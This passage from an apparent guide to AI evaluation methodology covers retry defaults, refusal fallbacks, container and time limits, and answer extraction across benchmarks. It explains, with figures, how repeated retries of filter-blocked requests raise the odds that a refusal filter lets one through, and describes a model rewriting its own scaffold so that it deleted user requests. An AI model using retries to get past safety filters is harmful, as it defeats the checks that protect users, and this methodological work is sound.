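3. The harness never pools several runs or picks the best one.

The argument works if failures are independent of what the model would have answered. Suppose every call fails with probability *q*, whatever the response. With *R* retries, an answer arrives with probability 1 − *q*^(*R*+1), and a correct answer arrives with probability *c*(1 − *q*^(*R*+1)). Dividing the second by the first gives *c*, so the answers that arrive are correct as often as they would have been without failures.

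But some failures depend on the response. Suppose half of a model's responses are long, and half of those exceed a time limit. Long responses are right 40% of the time and short ones 80%, so the model's true accuracy is 60%. If the harness retries each timed-out call until one succeeds, only a third of the responses it receives will be long, and measured accuracy will rise to 66.7%. Each retry happens within a single run, and nothing is pooled or hidden, so all three of Khurdi's conditions hold.

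Khurdi acknowledges that the software retries after any kind of error, which can draw a new response in the middle of a run, and that it doesn't log these retries. Without a log, nobody can check whether the errors were random. Of the five models' 1,088 main runs, 11 still ended in an error after three attempts, without changing the database. These errors are a reason for caution because they occurred on only two tasks, six with DeepSeek V3.2 on one and five with Claude Opus 4.6 on the other. An outage during those tasks could explain this, but so could something about the tasks that causes errors.

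Khurdi's first reason also depends partly on how the evaluator defines what is being tested. If the claim is about a whole system that a company might install, the retry is part of that system. But if the claim is about the model alone, the evaluator needs evidence that the failures were unrelated to the model's responses.

### What Inspect retries by default

By default, Inspect repeats individual requests without any limit. According to UK AISI, the first wait is three seconds, and the waits grow to 25 minutes by the tenth request and 30 minutes after that. These are the main settings:

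| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `max_retries` | Limits repeats of a request after a recoverable error | No limit |
| `attempt_timeout` | Abandons one slow attempt and tries again | Optional |
| `timeout` | Limits the total time for a request, including retries | Optional |
| `retry_refusals` | Redraws a response that the provider's filter blocked | None in the `react()` agent, three in `deepagent()` |
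| `fail_on_refusal` | Treats a blocked response as an error | Off |
| `retry_on_error` | Reruns an item that ended in an error | None |
| `fail_on_error` | Sets how many failed items the run tolerates | Stops at the first |

In UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*, a `max_retries` value of 1 allows two attempts in total. An `attempt_timeout` can produce the bias toward short responses described above, so it should be long enough that a working model almost never reaches it.

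The UK AI Security Institute warns that if a bug in an agent appears only with certain inputs, `retry_on_error` gives those items more chances than the others, so they may succeed more often. It recommends checking afterwards whether retried items have significantly different results, and Inspect stores the original errors in `error_retries` to allow this check. The institute recently made these retries resume from the latest checkpoint, so a retry may now continue a partly finished task instead of starting over.

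The retry counts from different refusal settings can multiply. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* states that `retry_on_error` treats a refusal like any other error once `fail_on_refusal` is on. Suppose a filter lets a request through 2% of the time, independently on each attempt. A one-step item gets one attempt in `react()` and four in `deepagent()`, which raises the chance that at least one gets through to 7.8%. With `fail_on_refusal` on and three item retries, the item gets 16 attempts in `deepagent()`, and the chance is 27.6%. An evaluator who changed only the agent and these two error settings might think the filter had become much weaker.

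A refusal can arrive as a successful call with an empty response. A harness that retries only after error codes won't retry it, but one that retries every empty response will. A fallback, like the one Vals AI used, sends the refused request to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response then names the model that answered. But if the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so the recorded refusal rate can rise just because the service is busy.

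For about an hour, Anthropic also keeps a record of which model answered a conversation and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. It identifies the conversation by its content, so repeated attempts at the same item may never reach the model the evaluator meant to test.

### Which failures to retry

The right response depends on what caused the failure and on whether the model had already begun to answer:

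| Failure | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| Rate limit, refused connection or server fault before any output | Resend the same request with growing waits. If it never succeeds, leave the item unscored and report the coverage. Count it as a failure only if the service itself is under test. |
| Request rejected as invalid | Resend once in case the fault was temporary, then look for an error in the request. |
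| Connection lost or time limit reached while the model may have been answering | Resend a fixed number of times and log each one. If the same items keep failing, record them as timeouts. |
| Successful call with no text | Read the stop reason and token count first. Resend only if they show neither a refusal nor an output that reached the cap. |
| Output cut off at the cap | Keep the result. If the cap was too low, raise it for every model and rerun all the items. |
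| Malformed output | Score the first response. If the real product would ask again, allow every model the same number of retries and publish the first-response score too. |
| Refusal | Keep the first response. To simulate a persistent user, fix the number of attempts in advance and also report the rate per attempt. |
| Crashed container or harness | Rerun the whole task from a clean start and keep the old log. If the agent's own actions caused the crash, keep the original result. |

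Timeouts are the hardest case because the log often can't show whether the server was stuck or the model was still working. Rerunning the affected items when server load is low, with a much longer time limit, usually helps distinguish the two. If the responses then arrive quickly, the server was probably at fault. If they are still slow, the original limit was too short for that model, and retrying under the same limit would have selected for its shorter answers.

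## Setting time, memory and step limits for agents

A time limit on a single question mostly affects a model's longest answers. In an agent test, one limit usually covers a whole task, in which the model may call tools, run programs and read their output over dozens of turns. Suppose an agent has 15 minutes and needs 60 model calls of 10 seconds each. The calls take 10 minutes, which leaves five for running programs. If the provider's servers are busy and each call takes 20 seconds, the calls need 20 minutes, and the agent fails even though it would have made the same decisions with faster responses.

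The container the agent works in also has a memory limit. If a program briefly exceeds it, for example while compiling code, the software that manages the container can kill the container, which ends the run. A multiple-choice test doesn't carry this risk because the model only produces text.

### What extra memory did to Terminal-Bench scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out in a command-line terminal, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

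Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of processor power and memory. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container exactly that amount and killed it as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's system allowed containers to exceed it briefly.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. These are the main results:

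| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (*p* = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Raising the resource limits as far as about three times the recommended amount mainly made the test more reliable. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the score hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed would not have produced a correct solution anyway.

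Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain at most 1.6 points of the gain. Most of the rest probably came from strategies that need a lot of memory or processor power, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

One example is the task `bn-fit-modify`, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a model of how several variables depend on each other). Some models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages, which works if the memory limit is generous. If the limit is tight, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which works under either limit. The memory limit therefore affects which model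 looks better at fitting Bayesian networks.

An out-of-memory crash is hard to classify because the agent's choice caused it, but the same choice would have been sensible under a higher limit. An evaluator who wants to test whether agents can work with little memory should tell them how much they have. Otherwise the test partly measures whether a model's usual approach happens to fit the container's memory limit.

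Anthropic recommends setting two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The gap leaves room for short spikes in use, and the upper limit keeps agents from solving tasks by brute force. The evaluator should choose the gap so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition, but other benchmarks will need a different multiple.

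The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and scores were 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory, or about three or four problems. A smaller effect is plausible because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

But even 1.54 points can matter on a leaderboard. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the top three models on September 1, 2026, scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. Vals AI ran all three with the same scaffold, but comparing them with another laboratory's score would also mean comparing two sets of machines. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads below three points on agent benchmarks until the setups are documented and matched.

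### Time limits that reverse a ranking

*FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finance work at Microsoft. In one of the three task types, agents had 60 seconds to answer each of 100 questions about customer balances, invoices and payments by querying a company database.

At low reasoning effort, the larger Claude Opus 4.7 had an accuracy of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. At the default effort, Opus fell to 0.27 while Haiku stayed at 0.40. With a 300-second limit, Opus was ahead again, and Haiku's accuracy rose by 0.24. Pauli and colleagues explain that Opus made slower, more deliberate sequences of tool calls and more often ran out of time during a search.

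Timeouts may not fully explain the 24-point drop. In the runs with the longer limit, Haiku finished 90% of these questions within 66 seconds. Unless many of them took between 60 and 66 seconds, the shorter limit should have cut off little more than 10%, which is too few to cause a drop that large. The servers may have been slower during the runs with the shorter limit.

The 60-second limit comes from Microsoft's own Finance Agent, which had the highest accuracy under it, at 0.77. Pauli and colleagues report that its lead over the general-purpose agents narrowed on most measures when those agents had more time and higher reasoning effort. A buyer who wants answers as quickly as in a chat can still use the original ranking, but it is weak evidence of which agent would do best on an overnight job.

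A simulation can test a model's decisions separately from its speed. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta, introduces Gaia2, a benchmark set on a simulated smartphone where messages keep arriving while the agent works. Some scenarios depend on timing. In one, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

Meta's researchers ran these scenarios with two clocks. The default clock stops while the harness waits for the model's server, then jumps forward by the time the response took to generate. Slow reasoning therefore uses up the agent's time, but repeated server errors don't. The other clock counts every action as one second, however long the model took.

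| Model | Generation time counts | Every action takes one second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0% | 34.4% |

GPT-5 made the better decisions with the one-second clock, but with the default clock it never made them in time. More reasoning lowered its score on the timed scenarios from 5.2% at minimal effort to 2.3% at low and 0% at high, but raised its score on the benchmark's search tasks from 26.2% to 79.6%.

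Both clocks have flaws. The default clock measures generation time from the harness's side, so slow responses from a busy server count against the model even when no request fails. Some scenarios also require several actions at almost the same moment, which may be impossible with a scaffold that allows one tool call per step. When Meta's researchers ran the test in real time, commercial models scored lower, largely because of rate limits. The researchers left those results out because nobody could reproduce them.

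### When the scaffold causes the timeouts

A timeout can have causes other than a slow model or server. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had models rewrite their own scaffolds, which Xu calls harnesses. Each model started from a 49-line program with a single tool for running commands, and revised it five times after reading logs of earlier attempts. Xu then compared the starting scaffold, the revised one and a commercial one on new tasks from five benchmarks, using each benchmark's official time limits.

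The revisions helped three of the four models, but not GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Luna's scaffold | Passed | Wrong answer | Timeout | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 46.5% | 44.1% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Luna's own revision | 37.2% | 30.0% | 30.6% | 2.2% |
| Codex (OpenAI's product) | 54.8% | 44.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Luna had added a routine that deletes old messages when the conversation gets long. Over three revisions, Luna reduced the history the routine kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Runs were getting longer because the model had lost information it needed, but Luna misread this as pointless repetition and cut the history further. In tasks with a simulated user, the routine could delete the user's request itself, and the model went on inspecting its environment until time ran out.

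Whether this revision looks like a failure or a success depends on how the harness counts timeouts. If timeouts count as failures, the revised scaffold scores about nine points lower than the starting one. If the harness dropped timeouts from the denominator, the starting scaffold would score about 49% (46.5 out of 94.4) and the revised one about 54% (37.2 out of 69.4). That improvement would be misleading, because dropping the timeouts removes mostly hard tasks. When Xu paired the runs task by task, well over half of the revised scaffold's timeouts matched runs in which the starting scaffold had given a wrong answer.

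Timeouts were also the most common kind of failure on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult agent tasks from 29 benchmarks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with two scaffolds each, and 453 of the 1,476 runs timed out with no answer. The six lower-scoring models timed out in 36.7% of their runs, compared with 18.7% for the top three.

Slower service could account for part of the speed gap between the weaker and stronger models, because the top three ran on their developers' own APIs while the other six ran through OpenRouter. The scaffold also affected timeouts. On matched tasks, 42% of runs timed out with Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, compared with 26% with the developers' own products or, for the six models on OpenRouter, Claude Code.

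Some timeouts are caused by a faulty task rather than by the agent. While choosing tasks for the set, Shi and colleagues found four from Gaia2 that no agent could finish, because their converted version never triggered the simulated events that the scoring program was waiting for. If every model times out on the same task, an evaluator should first check whether the task is broken.

### Step limits and token budgets

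A limit on the number of steps doesn't depend on server speed, so it makes results from different providers easier to compare. Gaia2 allows 200 steps per scenario. But scaffolds define a step differently. *FORCE-Bench* gave the Claude models up to 20 turns, each with one or more tool calls, and GPT-5.5 up to 20 tool calls in total. A Claude model that made three calls per turn could have made 60. The difference may have had little effect here, since the median was at most 12 calls for every model and task type whose figures Pauli and colleagues give in the text. On longer tasks, it would give one model a much larger budget.

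Step limits also penalize models that work in small steps. An agent that runs one command at a time uses up its steps sooner than one that puts ten commands into a script, even if both do the same work.

Token budgets avoid this problem, but they grow in a way that is easy to underestimate, because most scaffolds send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *s* tokens to the conversation, the total number of tokens the model reads is approximately

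$$s\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

Doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples its token use if the model processes the whole transcript again at each step. When each step adds 2,000 tokens, 100 steps use about 10 million tokens in total and 200 steps use about 40 million.

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI limits agents to 20 million tokens of input that the provider has stored from earlier turns, and 2 million tokens of new input and output, including reasoning. The agent in the example above would reach the 20-million-token limit after about 140 steps. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, models have reached these limits only in pathological cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

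An agent's score also depends on how the harness treats runs that reach a limit. Epoch AI's harness runs the tests on whatever code the agent has written so far, so an agent that had already fixed the bug and was only checking its work still passes. A harness that records every interrupted run as a failure would fail the same agent.

Epoch AI tells the model its budget at the start and how much is left after every turn, which lets the model plan for the limit. In Xu's study, GPT-5.6 Sol looked at images so often that it did not answer within 600 seconds on 22 of 34 tasks involving images or video. After the model revised its scaffold to limit the number of images and set a deadline for answering, it no longer timed out on these tasks, and its average score on them rose by 10.4 points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.3).

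### Dropped tasks and scaffold effects on SWE-bench Verified

If a task's environment doesn't work at all, changing the time or memory limit won't help, and evaluators often drop the task. OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, which it describes as a fixed subset validated on its own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, about an earlier model, lists the 23 omitted problems by name and reports that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the 477 problems, or 52.1% of all 500 if the omitted ones count as failures. If it had solved all 23, it would have scored 56.7%.

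Other evaluators drop different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 was evaluated on 477 tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, and later Anthropic releases on all 500. Epoch AI uses 484. Evaluators typically leave out a problem because its tests need network access or its software versions are incompatible. Epoch AI blocks the network to prevent cheating, which probably explains some of its exclusions.

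The effect on scores is usually small. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 problems would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The difference could be at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other problem and none of these 16. That is unlikely, because runs on that leaderboard had already solved 11 of them.

Changing the scaffold can make a much larger difference. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the effect of the environment moderate by comparison.

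In a separate analysis of eight models on 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues estimated a gap of 45.1 points between the best and worst model and 8.7 points between the best and worst scaffold. The wide gap between models is unsurprising because they ranged from the very small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. For two models of similar strength, 8.7 points is more than enough to change which one scores higher. On Harbor-Index, for example, GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of tasks with Codex and 19.5% with Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.7% with Claude Code, so it was either about seven points behind GPT-5.5 or one point ahead, depending on GPT-5.5's scaffold.

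Stronger models may depend less on the scaffold, at least on this benchmark. On Xu's 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% with the 49-line scaffold, 80% with Codex and 78% with its own revision. Yet Vals AI reports 96.2% for the same model with another simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Xu's problems may have been harder than average, and differences in reasoning effort, time limits or rules against looking up solutions could also contribute. Neither Xu nor Vals AI explains the gap, which is larger than either scaffold effect Epoch AI found.

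### When speed is part of the ability

Whether a time limit is fair depends on how useful a late answer is. If an agent takes so long to book a cab that it arrives after the meeting has started, the agent has failed, however good its reasoning was. For a bug fix, it rarely matters whether the agent took 20 minutes or 40. The limit in a coding test mainly serves to stop runs that would never end, so it should be long enough that extending it hardly changes the score.

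Even when speed matters, only part of it belongs to the model. The time an agent takes is roughly

$$T = \frac{\text{tokens generated}}{\text{tokens per second}} + T_{\text{programs}} + T_{\text{waiting}}$$

The number of tokens an agent generates depends mainly on the model, its reasoning effort and the scaffold. The number of tokens per second also depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is. Program running time depends on the container's processor, and waiting time depends on rate limits and retries. An agent that must generate 50,000 tokens within 15 minutes needs a little over eight minutes at 100 tokens per second, but at 40 tokens per second it needs almost 21 minutes and fails.

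*ARE* counts generation speed as a property of the model and server failures as a property of the infrastructure. This works reasonably well for a model that only its developer sells, because every customer gets roughly the same speed. For an open-weight model, generation speed depends heavily on the provider, so a timed score reflects both the model and the provider. The provider's speed can also change during the day. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its API, though it hasn't measured the effect. It suggests running agent tests at different times of day and on several days.

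An evaluator who is unsure which time limit to use can set a very long one and record when each model call and program starts and ends. If the agent doesn't know about the limit, these records show which runs would have finished within any shorter one, so a single set of runs can give scores for limits of 5, 15 and 60 minutes. This doesn't work for agents that know their deadline, because they may work differently when they have less time. Subtracting the time spent waiting for servers from each run's total shows how many timeouts the servers caused.

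## Finding and matching the answer

After a model produces an output, the harness grades it in three steps. It locates the answer in the text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. Suppose the key is 1200 and a model writes "The total comes to $1,200.00." The harness has to pick out "$1,200.00", remove the dollar sign, the comma and the ".00", and check whether the result equals 1200. An error at any step can cause a correct answer to be scored as zero, and the score alone doesn't show which step failed.

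### One pattern and five outputs

Take an invented question about which metal conducts electricity best, with the options A (iron), B (silver), C (copper) and D (lead). The prompt tells the model to finish with "Answer:" and a letter. The extractor is the regular expression `Answer: ([A-D])`, which looks for that word, a colon, a space and a capital letter from A to D, then keeps the letter from the first match. Here is what it does with five outputs:

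| Output | Letter found | What a person would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `Answer: **B**` | None | Correct, in bold type |
| `Answer: \boxed{B}` | None | Correct, in a box |
| `Answer: B or C` | B | No single answer |
| `Answer: Copper comes close, but silver conducts best.` | C | Correct, without the letter |
| `Answer: C. No, silver beats copper. Answer: B` | C | Correct, after a correction |

The pattern accepts only the hedge, the one response of the five that a person would reject. In the fourth row, it extracted the first letter of "Copper" as the model's choice.

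A better pattern is `Answer:\W*(?:boxed\W*)?([A-D])\b`, which allows punctuation or a box before the letter and requires the word to end after it. If the harness takes the last match, this pattern extracts the bold, boxed and corrected answers properly. It still accepts the hedge and finds no match in the sentence about copper. It also extracts A, the option for iron, from "Answer: A silver wire would conduct best", because the article "A" is also an option letter.

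Adding more patterns would catch more formats, but never all of them. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that the same model can box its answer on one MMLU question and give the text of the option, such as "fornix", on another. Formats also differ between models and between types of benchmark, so a pattern that works on one model's outputs may fail on another's.

### Strict or flexible, first or last

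A harness can apply two extractors to the same outputs. Strict extraction accepts an answer only in a prescribed place or between prescribed markers, while flexible extraction uses broader patterns to look for it anywhere in the text. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) used both with EleutherAI's harness to separate what a model knows from how well it follows the format.

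The gap between the strict and flexible scores is a useful warning sign, but the flexible score has errors of its own. One GSM8K question asks how many hair clips Natalia sold in April and May, and the answer is 72. If a model writes "Natalia sold 72 clips in those 2 months", a flexible rule that takes the last number extracts 2, and a strict rule that requires "#### 72" finds nothing. Both rules mark the correct answer wrong, so the true score can be higher than either.

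Whether to take the first match or the last depends on whether the model reasons before or after answering. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version tended to write "No" before working through the steps, and that "No" counted as its answer even when it then correctly concluded that the number was prime. The June version reasoned before answering, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Part of that gain may have come from the order of the text rather than better arithmetic.

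For models that reason in their visible output, taking the last match is a better default than taking the first. It fails when a model answers first and then discusses the other options in the same format. An evaluator can log every output in which the first and last matches differ, since the choice between them affects only those outputs.

### The Math-Verify re-evaluation

Hugging Face's leaderboard had already lost correct answers on DROP and GSM8K to badly chosen stop sequences. Its MATH-Hard test, made up of 1,324 difficult competition problems, lost them during extraction and grading. Models had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The harness converted the answer with SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and compared the result with the key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at every step, including these:

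| Step | Model's answer | What the old checker did |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | "So it's \frac{1}{9}" | Found nothing, because the required sentence was missing |
| Convert | "The final answer is $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$. I hope it is correct." | Reduced the whole equation to 0 |
| Compare | k = 1, where the key is 1 | Treated the two as different |

The DROP fault, in which a correct 10 stayed joined to the next word, was another failure of conversion.

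Hugging Face replaced the checker with its own Math-Verify, a three-line code change, and regraded all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard. On average, a model solved 61 more problems and gained 4.66 points, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because the models usually put the answer in a box that the old checker couldn't read. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. Some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra subsets, where answers are often sets or matrices.

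The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed almost completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several tests, many models rose by 200 places or more, though the top four stayed the same. An average shift of under five points would have made the problem seem much smaller.

Higher scores don't prove that the new grading is better, since a checker that accepted every answer would raise scores the most. But the listed failures are plainly errors, and the old Qwen scores were unusually low compared with the results Qwen's developers reported. Hugging Face reports no comparison with human graders. Some of Math-Verify's choices are also debatable. For example, it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is sensible on most problems but wrong if the question asks for an exact value.

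### Answers that the harness finds and still marks wrong

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of failure lowers scores. They ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and told the models to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. They graded the outputs with patterns adapted from EleutherAI's harness, then compared the results with labels from a large judge model. People who checked a sample of 3,212 labels agreed with the judge 97.5% of the time.

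The researchers split the lost points into parsing failures, where the pattern found no answer, and matching failures, where it found one but the comparison went wrong:

| Model and type of task | Change in score | From parsing | From matching | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, math | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | 13.3 places down |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | 17.6 places down |
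| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 4.7 places up |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | 2.1 places down |

Qwen-3 32B almost always wrote the required words on multiple-choice questions, so a log of unreadable outputs would have shown nothing unusual. The model lost points when the harness compared its answers with the correct ones. An exact match can fail just because a model writes "Final answer: B, silver" instead of "Final answer: B".

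The Gemma rows show that a model's rank depends on grading errors in other models' scores as well as its own. On questions about a passage, grading errors lowered Gemma's score by almost 29 points, but it fell only two places because most other models also lost a lot. On multiple choice, Gemma's score was accurate, but it rose almost five places because its competitors' scores were too low.

Larger models aren't reliably less affected by these errors. On math, parsing failures lowered the score of Llama-3 8B by only 0.8 points, but lowered that of the 70B version by 29.0. An evaluator who tested the pattern only on the 8B model would have had no reason to expect such a large drop on the 70B.

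*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, includes a smaller check with human graders. Three other models answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the prompt asked them to use the phrase "the answer is X". Each cell gives the score from pattern matching, then the score from a person reading the same outputs:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
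|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 89 | 79 / 85 | 80 / 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 / 66 | 59 / 73 | 59 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 / 92 | 59 / 90 | 82 / 93 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42 / 50 | 54 / 62 | 46 / 46 |

On MMLU, pattern matching put Gemma one question ahead of Qwen, while human graders put Qwen five questions ahead. With only 100 questions, neither lead is strong evidence about which model knows more. The two methods disagreed more on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, pattern matching produced a tie between Qwen and Gemma, where human graders found a 14-point gap. On GSM8K, it gave Gemma a 25-point lead over Llama, where human graders found a one-point gap. Sampling error can't explain the difference between a model's two scores on a benchmark, because both come from the same outputs.

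*EuroLLM-22B* reports that Gemma followed the format more closely, while the patterns missed the other models' bold, italic or boxed answers. The two studies aren't fully independent, since several institutions took part in both. But their findings are consistent with Hugging Face's earlier results, which came from a different checker and thousands of other models.

### When the extractor finds nothing

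A harness that finds no answer can score the item as zero, exclude it, try a second extractor or guess at random. Consider an invented run of 1,000 questions with ten options each. The extractor reads 900 answers, of which 600 are correct, and finds nothing in the other 100 outputs. Suppose a second extractor could read 80 of those, 50 of them correct:

| Fallback | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
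| Zero | 600 / 1,000 | 60.0% |
| Random guess | (600 + about 10) / 1,000 | About 61% |
| Second extractor, then zero | 650 / 1,000 | 65.0% |
| Exclusion | 600 / 900 | 66.7% |

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. Its extractor first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If it finds neither, it picks an option at random, so that every question has an answer.

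The official script also appears to assign a random answer when extraction fails. The developer chigkim notes this in *Ollama-MMLU-Pro*, an adaptation of the script that runs on other software and keeps its scoring method.

With exactly ten options, each unreadable output adds 0.1 correct answers on average. MMLU-Pro is slightly more generous. Wang and colleagues report that 83% of the questions have ten options and that the average is 9.47, which makes a guess worth about 11%. The expected gain over scoring unreadable outputs as zero is therefore

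$$\text{gain} \approx 0.11 \times u$$

where *u* is the share of outputs the extractor can't read. If 10% are unreadable, the score rises by about 1.1 points. If 1% are unreadable, it rises by 0.11 points, which matters only when models are extremely close. On Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* page, which the company has archived because scores have saturated, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 are 0.09 points apart, at 91.59% and 91.50%.

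Guessing also makes a broken run harder to recognize. If the extractor can't read any of a model's outputs, the model scores about 11% instead of zero, which looks like the result of a weak model rather than a faulty pattern. This could easily happen when someone combines parts of different harnesses. EvalScope, another evaluation framework, specifies the ending "ANSWER: [LETTER]" on its *MMLU-Pro* page, but neither pattern in the original paper matches "ANSWER" in capitals. chigkim's version makes the problem visible by reporting the number of guesses, the number that were correct, and a score that excludes guesses.

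TIGER-AI-Lab, which maintains *MMLU-Pro*, states in the benchmark's repository that different extraction methods had only a minor impact on the results, which is some evidence that the problem is usually small. That is plausible for models that copy the ending of the solved examples in the prompt. But Qwen's 14-point loss on MMLU-Pro with a different prompt and extraction pattern shows that it doesn't hold for every setup.

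An option in the same repository could distort scores more than the guessing does. One example command sets `--retry_wrong 2`, which TIGER-AI-Lab describes as retrying wrong answers and recommends for testing. If each new answer replaces the wrong one, a model with a 70% chance of getting each question right would score 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. Anyone copying the command should first check how the option affects the score.

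A second extractor is the most informative fallback, but it can't repair matching failures if it runs only when the pattern finds nothing. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this with a small model they trained to decide whether an answer matches the key. Using the model as a fallback raised the share of correct verdicts on multiple-choice tasks from 88.8% to 90.5%. Using it to grade every output raised the share to 97.7%, so the fallback achieved only about a fifth of that improvement.

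### The claim that GPT-4 had become worse at coding

In July 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that far fewer of GPT-4's programs ran in June than in March. They gave both versions 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, told them to write only the code, and sent each output unchanged to the site's automatic grader. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10%. Popular Science's *ChatGPT's accuracy has gotten worse, study shows* reported that ChatGPT's ability to generate code "got worse in a matter of months".

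The June version had started putting code fences around its programs. A code fence is a line of three backticks before and after the code, often with the name of the programming language, that tells a chat window to format the text as code. The grader received these marks as part of the program, and they aren't valid Python. Finxter's *No, GPT-4 Doesn’t Get Worse Over Time (FUD Debunked)* quotes the researcher Simon Boehm, who removed the marks and resubmitted the programs. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the paper had checked only whether the output would run unedited, not whether the code was correct.

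Chen and colleagues' revised paper includes the missing test:

| Model | March, unchanged | March, code only | June, unchanged | June, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 52% | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 46% | 2% | 48% |

In June, GPT-4 wrote 35 programs that worked, but 30 of them passed only after someone removed the extra text. Removing it turned an apparent drop of 42 percentage points into a gain of 18. That gain is only nine problems out of 50, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had improved, but these results no longer support the claim that it had become worse at programming.

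Another test in the paper had the opposite result. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 in an agent built with LangChain, a software framework, on questions that require several searches. The March version scored 1.2% and the June version scored 37.8%. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but LangChain couldn't parse its response, which wasn't in the expected format. The format problem probably made the March version look much worse than it was.

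### Whether format belongs in the score

Chen and colleagues still regard the code fences as a harmful change. The prompt had asked for code only, and if a company had fed GPT-4's output straight into other software, that software would have broken. On this view, an answer in the wrong form is a failure, and a benchmark that cleans it up before scoring overstates what the model can do for a user.

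In their *AI Snake Oil* reply, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found evidence that GPT-4's behavior had changed in response to certain prompts, but not that its capability had declined. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important skill but argue that it shouldn't distort measurements of knowledge, mathematics or reading. *EuroLLM-22B* recommends testing format-following separately, with benchmarks such as IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions.

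The case for separate tests is stronger for most benchmarks. A reader who sees only a 10% coding score can't tell whether the model writes bad programs or good programs with three backticks around them. With both scores, a reader who needs clean output can use the lower one. The size of the penalty is also arbitrary. Code fences lowered GPT-4's score by 60 points, even though a developer could remove them with a line or two of software.

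Small deviations can cause most of a change in score, even on a test of format. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no inside square brackets. Its compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but had begun to capitalize the first letter, which rarely matters outside case-sensitive software.
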